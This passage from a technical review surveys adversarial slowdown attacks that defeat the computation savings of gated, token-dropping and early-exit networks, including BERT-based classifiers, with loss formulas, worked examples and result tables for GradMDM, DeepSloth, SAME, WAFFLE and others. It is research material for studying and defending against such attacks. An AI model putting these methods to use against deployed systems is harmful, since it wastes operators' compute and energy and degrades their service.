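| 3 | its score squared | 0.501 and 0.249 | 72.1% |
| 4 | its score cubed | 0.519 and 0.231 | 73.4% |

In the experiment, too, most of the gain came between α = 2 and α = 3, although an example with two gates and invented scores isn't enough to explain results from a network with 32 gates. Pan and colleagues use α = 4, after running the baseline loss for the first 20 of 100 steps. Higher values did worse, with 72.5% at α = 5 and 69.0% at α = 6. Pan and colleagues suggest that these values concentrate too much on a few gates.

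The example assumes that raising either score by 0.1 requires the same amount of image distortion. Real gates differ in their sensitivity to pixel changes, so a high score is only a rough guide to which gate is easiest to open.

### Gates that close again

The baseline loss includes only gates that are still closed. A step that raises their scores can therefore push an open gate back below the threshold. That gate then re-enters the loss, and the next steps may reopen it but close another. Pan and colleagues observed this switching when they plotted SkipNet's gate scores during an attack. The attack has to hold as many as 32 gates open at once, or 53 in the 110-layer SkipNet that Tao and colleagues tested.

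Rewarding higher scores for open gates as well does not solve the problem, because the attack then spends part of its perturbation on layers that already run. GradAuto and GradMDM instead remove the part of each step that would lower the open gates' scores. Write c for the direction in which the closed gates' scores rise fastest, and f for the same direction for the open gates. If the two directions conflict, which means that their inner product ⟨c, f⟩ is negative, the attack replaces c with

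c′ = c − (⟨c, f⟩ / ‖f‖²) · f.

For an image of two pixels, let c be (3, 1) and f be (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2 and ‖f‖² is 2, so c′ is (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). Because c′ is perpendicular to f, a small step along it leaves the open gates' combined score unchanged. It still raises the closed gates' scores, by 80% as much as the original step would. If c and f do not conflict, the attack uses c unchanged. The GradMDM paper calls this method complexity gradient masking.

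The protection is incomplete. Because f describes the weighted sum of the open gates' scores, one score can still fall while another rises. The result also holds only for very small steps, and a step of ordinary size can cross a point where an earlier gate flips and the later scores jump. The attack also adds the gradient of the distortion term after the masking, and that gradient may lower the open gates' scores again.

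### Sudden spikes in the gradient

GradAuto also addresses a problem with step size. In one attack that Pan and colleagues plotted, the gradient stayed small for long stretches, then rose sharply when a gate opened, because opening a gate adds a layer to the computation. The sigmoid function that produces many gate scores makes the imbalance worse. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but only 0.0066 at −5, so the gradient from a firmly closed gate can be about 38 times weaker than that from a gate at its threshold.

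GradAuto divides the gate loss by the length of its gradient and multiplies the result by a constant K, so the gate term contributes a gradient of length K at every step, however steep the original loss is. Pan and colleagues describe this as making the loss Lipschitz continuous with constant K. The rescaling controls the step size, but it cannot remove the jumps in the network.

### How much computation the attacks restored

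The table gives average results on ImageNet. The ManiDP network skips channels instead of layers. Haque and colleagues had not tested ILFO on ManiDP or on the SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning, so those ILFO figures come from the GradAuto and GradMDM experiments. The last column shows the result of the formula above for the strongest attack in each row.

| Network | Computation saved | Restored by ILFO | Restored by GradAuto | Restored by GradMDM | Largest rise in computation |
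|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | 15% | 81% | 100% | 99% | 18% |
| SkipNet with reinforcement learning | 30% | 47% or 50% | 89% | 73% | 38% |
| ManiDP | 49% | 86% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| SACT | not given | 91% | 100% | 99% | not known |

A complete success against plain SkipNet adds less computation than a partial success against the version trained with reinforcement learning, because that version skips more. On CIFAR-10, GradMDM restored only 30% of the computation saved by a SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning, and ILFO restored 5%. If that network saves half its computation, as SkipNet did in its designers' own CIFAR-10 tests, restoring 30% of the saving still increases computation by 30%, about the same increase as GradMDM caused on ImageNet by restoring 73%.

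Neither paper explains why the SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning is harder to attack. The training rewards every skipped block, so it may push the gate scores further below the threshold, and an attack would then have to raise them more to make a block run. Comparing how far the scores fall below the threshold in the two versions of SkipNet would test this.

The published figures do not show that GradMDM improves on GradAuto, although the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes it as a refinement. Both papers measure image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher values mean less distortion. On the SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning, GradAuto restored 88.9% of the computation saved by skipping at 54.5 decibels, and GradMDM restored 76.1% at 54.3. With much fainter perturbations, GradAuto restored 71.0% at 78.1 decibels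 and GradMDM 57.5% at 73.9. The GradMDM paper compares its attack with ILFO and, on SACT, with DeepSloth, an attack on early exits, but not with GradAuto. The two papers' set-ups may not match exactly, since their ILFO results on this network differ slightly, but that difference is under three percentage points, much smaller than the gap between GradAuto and GradMDM.

Both papers also tested their remedies separately on this network. In GradAuto, normalising the gradient alone raised the restored share from 46.9% to 86.9%, removing conflicts alone raised it to 52.3%, and doing both raised it to 88.9%. In GradMDM, the share was 49.6% with the baseline loss, 69.0% with the power loss alone, 54.0% with masking alone and 73.4% with both. Conflicts between gates therefore seem to explain only a small part of the baseline's weakness.

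Differences of a few percentage points in the GradMDM results deserve little weight. The loss that also rewards open gates restored 48.5% in one table and 38.1% in another, and masking without the power loss is listed as both 54.0% and 50.7%. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs.

### Perturbations smaller than one brightness step

In the main ImageNet tests, GradMDM's mean squared error was between 0.08 and 0.11 and ILFO's was about 0.25, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The typical change per pixel value, which is the square root of this error, was about a third of a brightness step for GradMDM and half a step for ILFO.

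It is unclear how much of the effect would survive saving the image, because the mean squared error does not show how the perturbation is spread across pixel values. If every value moved by a third of a step, rounding to the whole steps of an image file would erase the perturbation. The mean squared error would be about the same if 11% of the values moved by a full step and the rest did not change, but rounding would then erase nothing.

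The tanh formula may have made GradMDM look weaker than it is. When Pan and colleagues kept the pixels in range by direct projection, as PGD does, the attack restored 77.5% of the saved computation with an error of only 0.02. They used tanh in the main tests for a fair comparison with ILFO.

GradMDM also lowers the network's accuracy unless the attacker adds a classification loss to the attack. Without that loss, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.5% to 36.2% for SkipNet and from 78.2% to 33.8% for SACT. With it, accuracy was 77.5% and 78.2%, and the attack still restored the same share of the computation that skipping saves.

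Each perturbation fits only one image. GradMDM computes it in 100 steps, each of which runs the network forwards and backwards. The attacker therefore does more than a hundred times as much computation as the attack adds when the victim processes the image once. On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, GradMDM's 100 steps took about 1.2 seconds and ILFO's 300 steps took about two. The effort makes more sense if the attacker can reuse the image, or if the victim, unlike the attacker, runs on a small battery.

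### One patch for every image

An attacker can spread this work over many images by reusing one perturbation. In *SlowFormer* (2024), Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues trained a single square patch that increases a vision transformer's computation when pasted onto any image. They attacked three methods of dropping tokens.

A-ViT gives each token a halting score in every block and drops the token when the sum of its scores reaches a threshold just below 1, such as 0.99. At that threshold, a token that scores 0.3 in each block is dropped after four blocks. If an attack lowers the score to 0.08, the sum is only 0.96 after all twelve blocks, so the token is never dropped early. SlowFormer trains a patch to delay halting by reversing the sign of the losses that trained A-ViT to halt tokens early.

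Adaptive Token Sampling (ATS) scores each token by the attention it receives from the classification token, which gathers information for the final answer. It then samples at evenly spaced points along the cumulative scores and keeps one copy of each token selected. If four tokens score 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and there are four sampling points, three points fall on the first token, so ATS keeps only two different tokens. If the four scores are equal, each point falls on a different token and ATS keeps all four. The adversarial patch is therefore designed to spread attention evenly across the tokens.

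AdaViT places a small decision network before each block to choose which tokens, attention heads and parts of the block to run. Its training includes a loss that keeps the use of these components close to a target. SlowFormer sets that target to zero and reverses the sign of the loss, which trains the adversarial patch to activate as many of these components as possible.

The patch measures 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, covering 8% of the area and, according to the supplement to *SlowFormer* (2024), 16 of the 196 image tokens. Navaneet and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's training images and tested it on held-out images. Random patches had almost no effect, and patches trained to cause wrong answers usually reduced computation. Against ATS in the small model, such a patch cut computation from 3.1 to 2.4 billion operations per image. A likely reason is that the network concentrates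 its attention on the patch and drops other tokens.

Smaller patches also worked. In the smallest A-ViT model, a patch covering 2% of the image restored 90% of the computation the model had saved, and one the size of a single token restored 27%. The full-sized patch restored 100% but cut accuracy from 71.4% to 4.7%. When Navaneet and colleagues also trained this patch to preserve the model's answers, it restored 92% and left accuracy at 68.5%.

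### One perturbation for each image

*DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) attacked the same three methods with PGD, computing a separate perturbation for each image. No pixel could change by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps. One part of the loss keeps tokens in use, and another preserves the original prediction. The first part pushes A-ViT's summed halting scores towards zero, ATS's token scores towards a uniform distribution, and every AdaViT decision towards "keep".

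The table compares the two attacks on models of the same size, which need 4.6 billion operations per image when they drop nothing. Each cell shows billions of operations before and after the attack, then the share of the saved computation that the attack restored and the increase in computation.

| Method of dropping tokens | SlowFormer, one patch | DeSparsify, one perturbation per image |
|---|---|---|
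| A-ViT | 3.7 to 4.6 (99% restored, 24% rise) | 3.57 to 4.60 (100% restored, 29% rise) |
| ATS | 3.1 to 4.0 (60% restored, 29% rise) | 3.09 to 4.20 (74% restored, 36% rise) |
| AdaViT | 2.25 to 3.2 (40% restored, 42% rise) | 2.25 to 3.27 (44% restored, 45% rise) |

Yehezkel and colleagues write in their introduction that their DeSparsify attack on ATS increases operations by 74%, but 74% is the share of the operations saved by ATS that the attack restores. DeSparsify lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, whereas the patches in the table left accuracy below 3%.

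AdaViT loses the smallest share of its saving but has the largest rise in computation. Attacks also seem unable to remove part of its saving. Yehezkel and colleagues found that it uses no tokens in blocks 4, 10 and 12 even on clean images, and their attack could not change this. Navaneet and colleagues enlarged their patch to cover the whole image and still reached only 4.18 billion operations. That figure may be closer to AdaViT's real maximum than 4.6 billion, although a stronger attack could exceed it.

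Researchers disagree about how vulnerable ATS is. Yehezkel and colleagues consider it less vulnerable than A-ViT and AdaViT because its attention scores were not trained for dropping tokens. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues call such mechanisms more brittle in their 2026 survey, *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, and attribute that view to the DeSparsify paper. With a separate perturbation for each image, ATS ranks between the other two in both the share of saved computation restored and the rise in computation. With a single perturbation for all images, it loses the least, 14% of its saving, compared with 19% for AdaViT and 25% for A-ViT.

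Images that normally need little computation were easier to attack. In the ATS tests, the attack increased the average from 2.7 billion to 4.2 billion operations for images that normally need less computation, but only from 3.3 billion to 3.9 billion for those that need more.

### From benchmarks to deployed systems

A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists for the tested network and image, but a weak result is poor evidence of safety because the search may have missed a better perturbation. ILFO restored about half of the computation saved by the SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning, and GradAuto later restored 89%. GradMDM's 30% on CIFAR-10 could also reflect the attack's limits rather than the network's robustness.

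Perturbations made for one network varied in how well they worked on others. GradMDM perturbations made for plain SkipNet restored 42.5% of the saved computation in the SkipNet version trained with reinforcement learning, where a direct attack restored 73.4%. The same perturbations restored 93.7% in ManiDP. DeSparsify perturbations made for one of three token-dropping methods mostly failed against the other two. Training a perturbation against all three at once restored between 38% and 93%, but required access to all three.

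The main results in these papers are operation counts, which may not match running time or energy use. Yehezkel and colleagues point out that the A-ViT and AdaViT implementations only set dropped tokens to zero and still process them. The savings from both methods, and the attacks' effect on those savings, therefore exist only in the operation counts until the software skips those tokens.

The choice of images can matter as much as the attack. The smallest A-ViT model uses 0.87 billion operations per image on ImageNet and only 0.11 billion on CIFAR-10. SlowFormer eliminated the whole saving on ImageNet, which increased computation by 45%. On CIFAR-10 it eliminated 41% of the saving, but computation rose more than fivefold, to 0.58 billion operations. A model processing images from a car camera that mostly films empty roads might also save a lot of computation, so an attack could increase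 its computation sharply, but neither benchmark measures this.

Navaneet and colleagues argue that a patch is more practical than changes to individual pixels, because changing pixels on a robot requires access to the data passing from the camera to the computer. But in their experiments they pasted the patch digitally, in the same position during training and testing. A printed patch would also have to work at different distances and angles and under different lighting.

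## Experiments that keep early exits from being taken

Attacks that make an image classifier give wrong answers rarely slow down a multi-exit network (one with early exits). They often make it stop sooner, because its early exits become confident in the wrong class. Hong and colleagues measured this in 2020 and then built DeepSloth, an attack that lowers the exits' confidence instead of causing wrong answers. In 2023, several groups adapted the idea to language classifiers, where an attacker has to change whole letters or words, and where some networks stop when their exits agree, not when one exit is confident.

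### Efficacy

Hong and colleagues measure how early a network stops with a score from 0 to 1, which they call efficacy. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of test images that have left the network against the share of its full computation used so far. It is close to 1 if almost every image leaves near the start, and 0 if every image runs to the end.

Take the earlier example of a network with exits at 25%, 60% and 100% of its full cost, where 50%, 30% and 20% of inputs leave. The curve has a height of 0.5 between 25% and 60% of the computation and 0.8 between 60% and 100%, so the area is

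0.5 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.495.

That network's average cost was 50.5%, so its efficacy equals the share of computation it saves. The two match for any arrangement of exits as long as the curve rises in steps. Hong and colleagues join the measured points with straight lines instead, so their scores only approximate the saving. If an attack lowers efficacy from e to e′, average computation rises by a factor of about

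(1 − e′) / (1 − e).

Efficacy also depends on the thresholds. Hong and colleagues chose thresholds that maximise efficacy while reducing the network's best accuracy by at most 5%, and they repeated the tests with a limit of 15%.

### Why wrong answers do not cause delays

Their multi-exit version of VGG-16, an image classifier, has 14 exits and an efficacy of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 at the 5% limit. Standard PGD, which raises the error of the final classifier, cut the network's accuracy from 89% to 29% but left efficacy almost unchanged, at 0.79. A variant that raises the average error over all the exits cut accuracy to 10% and raised efficacy to 0.85, so the network did about a third less computation than on clean images. The effect was larger in a 56-layer residual network with 27 exits, where the same variant raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82 and cut accuracy to 1%.

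The two attacks fail to slow the network for different reasons. Standard PGD barely changes the features in the early layers, so the early exits respond much as they do to the clean image. Averaged PGD changes what the early exits predict, but it makes them confident in a wrong class, and a confident error triggers the stopping rule just as a confident correct answer does. Hong and colleagues also plotted VGG-16's features for pictures of dogs and found that DeepSloth moved the features in the middle layers less than the PGD attacks did.

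### Making every exit unsure

DeepSloth uses the same PGD procedure with a different goal. For a task with m classes, let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of 1/m. Each round updates the perturbation v by

v ← Π( v − α · sign(∇ᵥ Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x + v), u)) ),

where Fᵢ is the output of early exit i and L is the cross-entropy between that output and u:

L = − (1/m) Σ log pⱼ.

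The minus sign in front of α makes each step lower L and bring the exits closer to uniform.

An exit converts the raw class scores into probabilities. The slope of L with respect to the raw score of class j is pⱼ − 1/m. Lowering L therefore means lowering the scores of classes with probabilities above 1/m and raising the others, until all the probabilities are equal.

The table shows one exit with three classes. Under the confidence rule, the network stops there if its confidence is at least 0.8. Under the entropy rule, it stops if the entropy is below 0.5. The numbers are invented for illustration.

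| Input | Output of the exit | Confidence | Entropy | L | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 2.05 | stop |
| Attack on the answer | 0.04, 0.92, 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 2.17 | stop |
| DeepSloth | 0.38, 0.33, 0.29 | 0.38 | 1.09 | 1.10 | continue |

The attack on the prediction changes the predicted class but slightly raises the exit's confidence. DeepSloth brings confidence close to its minimum of 0.33 and entropy close to its maximum of 1.10, so the image does not exit under either the confidence rule or the entropy rule. The first class still scores slightly higher than the others, so this output would not reset an agreement rule's count of matching predictions.

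### Results for images

Hong and colleagues ran the attack for 30 steps per image, with their usual budget of 0.03. They also computed shared perturbations, one for each class and one for all images. The table gives efficacy at the 5% accuracy limit. The per-class figures are averages over ten classes.

| Network and data | No attack | One perturbation per image | One per class | One for all images |
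|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Perturbations made for each image removed almost all of the computational savings in every case. For VGG-16, average computation rose to about 4.3 times its normal level on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 times on Tiny ImageNet, where many clean images already exit late. The attack also cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that tiny differences decide the label when all ten class probabilities are nearly equal.

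Perturbations made for many images are much weaker than those made for a single image, but they still lower efficacy more than random noise with the same budget, which reduced it by about 3% at most. A single perturbation for all images tended to push predictions towards a few classes. For example, the network labelled about 17% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images as birds, up from about 10%. Since classes such as trucks and birds have very different features, Hong and colleagues expected a separate perturbation for each class to work better, and it did. However, the attacker has to know in advance which class the images will belong to.

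Choosing thresholds under a looser accuracy limit reduces the extra computation caused by weak attacks but increases it for strong ones. With the 15% limit, VGG-16 has an efficacy of 0.89 on CIFAR-10. A single perturbation for all images lowers this only to 0.86 and raises average computation by about 27%, compared with 65% at the stricter limit. Perturbations for individual images still lower efficacy to 0.04 and multiply computation by almost nine, compared with 4.3 at the stricter limit.

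The attack's effect also depends on how the perturbation's size is measured. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 kept an efficacy of 0.12 when Hong and colleagues limited the sum of all pixel changes, and 0.22 when they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length. They suggest that these versions of the attack are harder to optimise. All these results come from white-box attacks on the network under test. The perturbations also slowed some other networks, though less. Adversarial training reduced the slowdown but didn't remove it.

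### Changing the path and keeping the answer

A slightly uneven target also lets the attacker choose the network's answer. In the three-class example, the target 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 is flat enough that neither stopping rule triggers an exit, but it still favours the first class. If that class is correct, the network does all its computation and returns the right label.

Hong and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. The variant that favours the true label lowered efficacy to 0.02 and left accuracy at 81%, seven or eight points below normal. A variant that favours a wrong label lowered efficacy to 0.01 and accuracy to 4%. Efficacy was almost the same while accuracy differed by 77 points, so an attacker can control the path and the answer largely independently.

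The distinction matters when one company runs the network and another uses its answers, because a slowdown that preserves accuracy harms only the company that pays for the computation. The variant needed 75 steps instead of 30. The result comes from one network and one set of small images, but the attacks on gates and tokens described earlier also kept accuracy close to normal while restoring most of the computation, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to VGG-16.

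### SAME

An attacker who changes text has to choose from a finite set of edits, and the budget limits how many words change. Text can't be shifted slightly, the way a pixel can be changed by 0.03, because a language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and most points between two embeddings do not correspond to any word.

In *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) present SAME, a white-box attack that may edit up to 10% of the words in an input. They tested it on GLUE, a collection of language-classification tasks, against two early-exit designs built on BERT and related language models. DeeBERT stops when the entropy of an exit's prediction is low enough. PABEE, the agreement rule of Zhou and colleagues, stops once the predicted label has stayed the same over enough consecutive exits.

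To attack the entropy rule, SAME pushes every exit towards a uniform output, as DeepSloth does. To attack the agreement rule, it adds a second loss that gives each exit a different target label from the previous exit's. The target is the exit's most probable label, or its second most probable if the first was the previous exit's target. For example, if every exit predicts A in a two-label task, the targets are B, A, B, A and so on. An input that met every target would keep the count of matching labels at zero.

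In a twelve-layer model that stops after six matches in a row, an attacker needs to change the predicted label only once, at the right point, to prevent an early exit. If the seventh classifier is the first to disagree, the count has reached only five and falls back to zero. The five remaining classifiers can't bring it to six, so the input runs through every layer. A change at the third classifier would delay the exit by only two layers, because the count could still reach six at the ninth.

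SAME also concentrates on exits that the input has not yet passed. In the loss, exits before the current stopping point get a constant weight, and from that point on the weights grow exponentially, for instance 1, 2, 4 and 8.

To find an edit, the attack first uses the gradient of the loss to pick out influential words. It then estimates how replacing word s with word t would change the loss:

change ≈ (E(t) − E(s)) · ∇L,

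where E stands for the words' embeddings and ∇L for the gradient at the original word. Chen and colleagues' printed formula selects the word with the largest increase. Since both losses measure the distance to the attacker's targets, the attack actually has to look for the largest decrease. A second version of SAME edits characters instead. It swaps neighbouring letters, inserts or deletes a character, or substitutes one that looks the same. Both versions generate 100 candidates at each step, run the network on them and continue with the five that exit latest. The estimate therefore only has to suggest good candidates, because the real exit layer decides between them.

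In one film review, SAME changed "but" to "bujt". The word marks the turn from criticism to praise, and without it the early exits gave no clear prediction. TextBugger, which aims to change the model's answer, left "but" intact and misspelt "deeper" as "deper".

The table gives the results on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Speed-up is the number of layers in the model divided by the number it ran, so 1.00 means that it ran every layer. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words with synonyms to change the model's answer.

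| Stopping rule and language model | No attack | TextFooler | SAME, words | SAME, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, BERT | 2.40 | 1.83 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Entropy, RoBERTa | 2.31 | 2.09 | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| Agreement, BERT | 1.66 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Agreement, ALBERT | 2.67 | 2.12 | 1.26 | 1.37 |

In the first row, the attack on words raised the average number of layers used from about 5 of 12 to about 11. Chen and colleagues report such results as the share of the speed-up above 1 that is lost, here 93%. By comparison, the attack restored 84% of the layers that early exits had saved. Their averages across all tasks, about 75% for the entropy rule and 85% for the agreement rule, also measure lost speed-up, so they look somewhat higher than the percentages reported for attacks on gates.

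Most of the effect on the agreement rule came from the disagreement loss. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, that loss alone cut the speed-up from 1.58 to 1.11, and the complete attack cut it to 1.10. With a much smaller budget, which allowed edits to at most 3% of words, SAME still removed around 70% of the entropy rule's speed-up in BERT.

Attacks designed to change the model's answers had less predictable effects on speed. Most reduced the speed-up somewhat, but HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, raised the speed-up of a RoBERTa model from 2.09 to 6.48 on QQP, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. This shows that confident errors can also make a language classifier faster.

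The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports that SAME slows models by up to five times. The main results of Chen and colleagues show no slowdown that large. An attack can at most cancel a model's speed-up, and the fastest model they tested had a speed-up of 3.56. The largest increase in layers run was about 2.6 times, in an ALBERT model with the agreement rule.

### WAFFLE

Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, turned two existing attacks on answers into slowdown attacks, which they call WAFFLE. They replaced the original goal with a score for how undecided the exits are:

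score of an exit = 1 − (1/(N − 1)) · Σ |pⱼ − 1/N|,

where N is the number of classes. With two classes, an exit that returns 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, and one that returns 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.8. The published formula adds up the exits' scores, but Coalson and colleagues also state that the total lies between 0 and 1, which requires an average. The limit matters because the search stops when the score passes a set value. DeepSloth's loss has no upper limit, and they found that using it directly led to text completely different from the original.

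The stronger version of WAFFLE builds on TextFooler and needs no gradients. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the deletion raises the score. Starting with the most influential word, it collects synonyms that are the same part of speech and uses a separate language model to discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much. If any of the remaining synonyms bring the score past the set value, the attack picks the one among them that is closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym with the highest score and moves to the next word. In one example, replacing "He" with "Her" kept a sentence from taking any of the 11 early exits.

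WAFFLE has no separate loss for exit rules based on agreement, but exits with near-even probabilities tend to predict different labels anyway. If three consecutive exits give label A probabilities of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53, the predicted label changes twice, although the probabilities barely differ.

Coalson and colleagues tested seven GLUE tasks and three stopping rules. The third, PastFuture, combines the predictions of earlier exits with estimates of what later exits would predict. The table shows efficacy on QNLI, with accuracy in brackets.

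| Stopping rule | No attack | TextFooler | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT (entropy) | 0.35 (88%) | 0.33 (78%) | 0.10 (62%) |
| PABEE (agreement) | 0.31 (91%) | 0.18 (33%) | 0.06 (51%) |
| PastFuture (past and future exits) | 0.50 (92%) | 0.19 (52%) | 0.07 (58%) |

TextFooler barely changed DeeBERT's efficacy, which rose from 0.36 to 0.40 on QQP. It had more effect on the other two exit rules. If an attack changes the label in the later layers but leaves the first few exits unchanged, the exits disagree and the agreement rule keeps the model running, even though the attacker only wanted a wrong answer.

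WAFFLE's gradient-based version ran faster but was weaker. On the same task, it reduced efficacy to 0.19, 0.23 and 0.33. Adding a single word can also slow a model down slightly on any input. Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words at the start of film reviews, and "unable" lowered efficacy the most, by 9%. Repeating it three times lowered efficacy by 18%.

The TextFooler version needs no gradients, but it computes its score from the output of every exit, and an ordinary user sees only the final answer. *SlowBERT* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement. It also substitutes words, but it can infer from the response time where an input left the network. In the worst case, it multiplied the computation of a multi-exit BERT by 4.57.

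### Which stopping rule is weakest

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex stopping rules are more vulnerable, with PastFuture the weakest, followed by PABEE and then DeeBERT. The drop in efficacy supports this order, but PastFuture also saved more computation before the attack, so there were more savings to remove. On QNLI, WAFFLE multiplied computation by about 1.9 for PastFuture and by about 1.4 for both PABEE and DeeBERT. The comparison also mixes language models, because DeeBERT ran on BERT and the other two on ALBERT.

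Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the language model matters at least as much as the exit rule. On BERT, SAME's word edits removed 90% of the entropy rule's speed-up and 86% of the agreement rule's. Coalson and colleagues found the reverse order. With the entropy rule, RoBERTa kept much more of its speed-up than BERT did on most tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute to RoBERTa's longer training on more text.

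The agreement rule does limit how much computation an attack can add. A twelve-layer model that needs six matches in a row cannot stop before its seventh layer, so no attack can multiply its computation by more than 12/7, or about 1.7.

### Whether the edited text keeps its meaning

Changing one word can alter the meaning of a sentence, whereas a change of 0.03 in a pixel almost never alters what a picture shows. WAFFLE turned "Mount Olympus towers up from the center of the earth" into a sentence that begins "Install Olympus towers up". In CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, it changed "if I can" to "if me can". The edited sentence is no longer acceptable, so its original label is wrong, and the measured loss of accuracy comes partly from such labels. The measurements of computation do not depend on the label, but a careful reader or a grammar checker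 might notice such edits.

Coalson and colleagues examined 100 of the most effective edited texts and found that the subject and verb no longer agreed in 84 of them and that a name had changed in 31. But they found the same patterns in texts from ordinary attacks, which aim to change the model's answer and hardly slowed the models, so bad grammar alone does not explain the slowdown. The share of edited words was also unrelated to the delay. They suggest that both kinds of attack move the text away from what the model saw in training, but that ordinary attacks raise confidence in a wrong label while WAFFLE lowers confidence in every label.

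Chen and colleagues did not explicitly limit changes in meaning, but afterwards they used a separate language model to rate how similar the edited film reviews were to the originals, with 1 meaning identical. Character edits scored 0.96 on average and word edits 0.89. Word edits also lowered accuracy on these reviews from 90% to 64%. A version of SAME that also targets the answer lowered accuracy to 24% with the same slowdown. Neither group built a version that preserves accuracy, so there is still no counterpart for text to DeepSloth's 81% result.

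### Language models that generate text

All of these experiments test classifiers, which give one answer per input. A text generator produces one token at a time and can exit at a different layer for each. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published attack that slows a generator by keeping it from exiting early. Chen and colleagues left this case to future work in 2023. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey from September 2026, covers attacks on generators, but most of them make the output longer. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) studies language models with early exits, but it examines how exit depth affects safety, not speed.

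The closest experiment concerns speculative decoding, in which a lightweight draft process proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Each rejection wastes work, much as a missed early exit does. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes short suffixes that cause more rejections. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the suffixes raised the average time per problem from 26 to 42 seconds without reducing accuracy.

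One possible reason for the gap is that attackers can add more computation by lengthening a generator's output than by blocking its early exits. If early exits save half of a generator's computation, blocking all of them doubles the computation per token. Engorgio, one of the attacks in the survey, makes outputs 2 to 13 times as long. An attacker who could do both would multiply the two effects, so early exits may still matter in generators even if they are not the first target.

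## Adaptive and fixed networks compared under attack

To make a fixed network give a wrong answer, an attacker follows the gradient of the classification loss, which shows how each pixel affects the answer. In an adaptive network, that gradient describes only the path the current image takes. The attacker's next step may open or close a gate and send the image down a different path, where the gradient no longer applies. Tao and colleagues call this problem the lagged gradient. It first appeared in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021), which covers only networks for three-dimensional scans.

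Slowdown attacks on gates include the gate scores in their loss, so they optimize the input to change those scores directly. A classification loss does not include them, and ordinary backpropagation treats each gate's decision as a constant.

### The missing term

A gated residual block adds its correction R(f) to the feature f when the gate's decision g is 1:

f′ = f + g · R(f).

An ordinary attack treats g as a fixed 0 or 1, so its derivative with respect to the image x is

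∂f′/∂x = ∂f/∂x + g · ∂R(f)/∂x.

But the gate's decision also depends on the image. Writing it as g(x) and applying the product rule gives

∂f′/∂x = ∂f/∂x + g(x) · ∂R(f)/∂x + (∂g/∂x) · R(f).

The ordinary attack omits the last term, which is the slope of the gate times R(f), the jump that a flip causes. When the gate is closed, only this term contains information about the skipped block.

A hard gate makes the term useless, because its slope is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself. Tao and colleagues therefore replace the gate with a sigmoid:

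ĝ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · (G(x) − τ))).

Here G(x) is the gate score, τ the threshold and λ the steepness. The slope of ĝ with respect to the score is λ · ĝ · (1 − ĝ), which reaches its maximum of λ/4 at the threshold. A high λ makes ĝ closely approximate the hard gate, but the slope is then almost zero a short distance from the threshold.

The substitution follows a standard technique, backward pass differentiable approximation. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the attacker runs the original component in the forward pass and differentiates a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. Tao and colleagues instead use the soft gate in both passes because the attack worked better that way. For an image network, their attack takes as much computation as an attack on the full fixed network, because it computes R(f) even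 for blocks that the gates skip.

### A step that crosses a threshold

Suppose the image is a single number x, and the network's score for the correct class is

s(x) = 2 − 5(x − 0.8)² + 2g(x).

The gate opens at x = 1, and the block it controls then adds 2 to the score. The attacker starts at x = 0.9, where the score is 1.95, and may change x by up to 0.3 to lower the score.

With the gate closed, the slope at 0.9 is −1, so the score seems to fall towards the right. The ordinary attack moves to 1.2, where the gate is open and the score is 3.2, well above where the attack started. If the gate had stayed closed, the score would be 1.2. The slope at 1.2 is −4, so following the gradient still moves the attack to the right, away from the gate.

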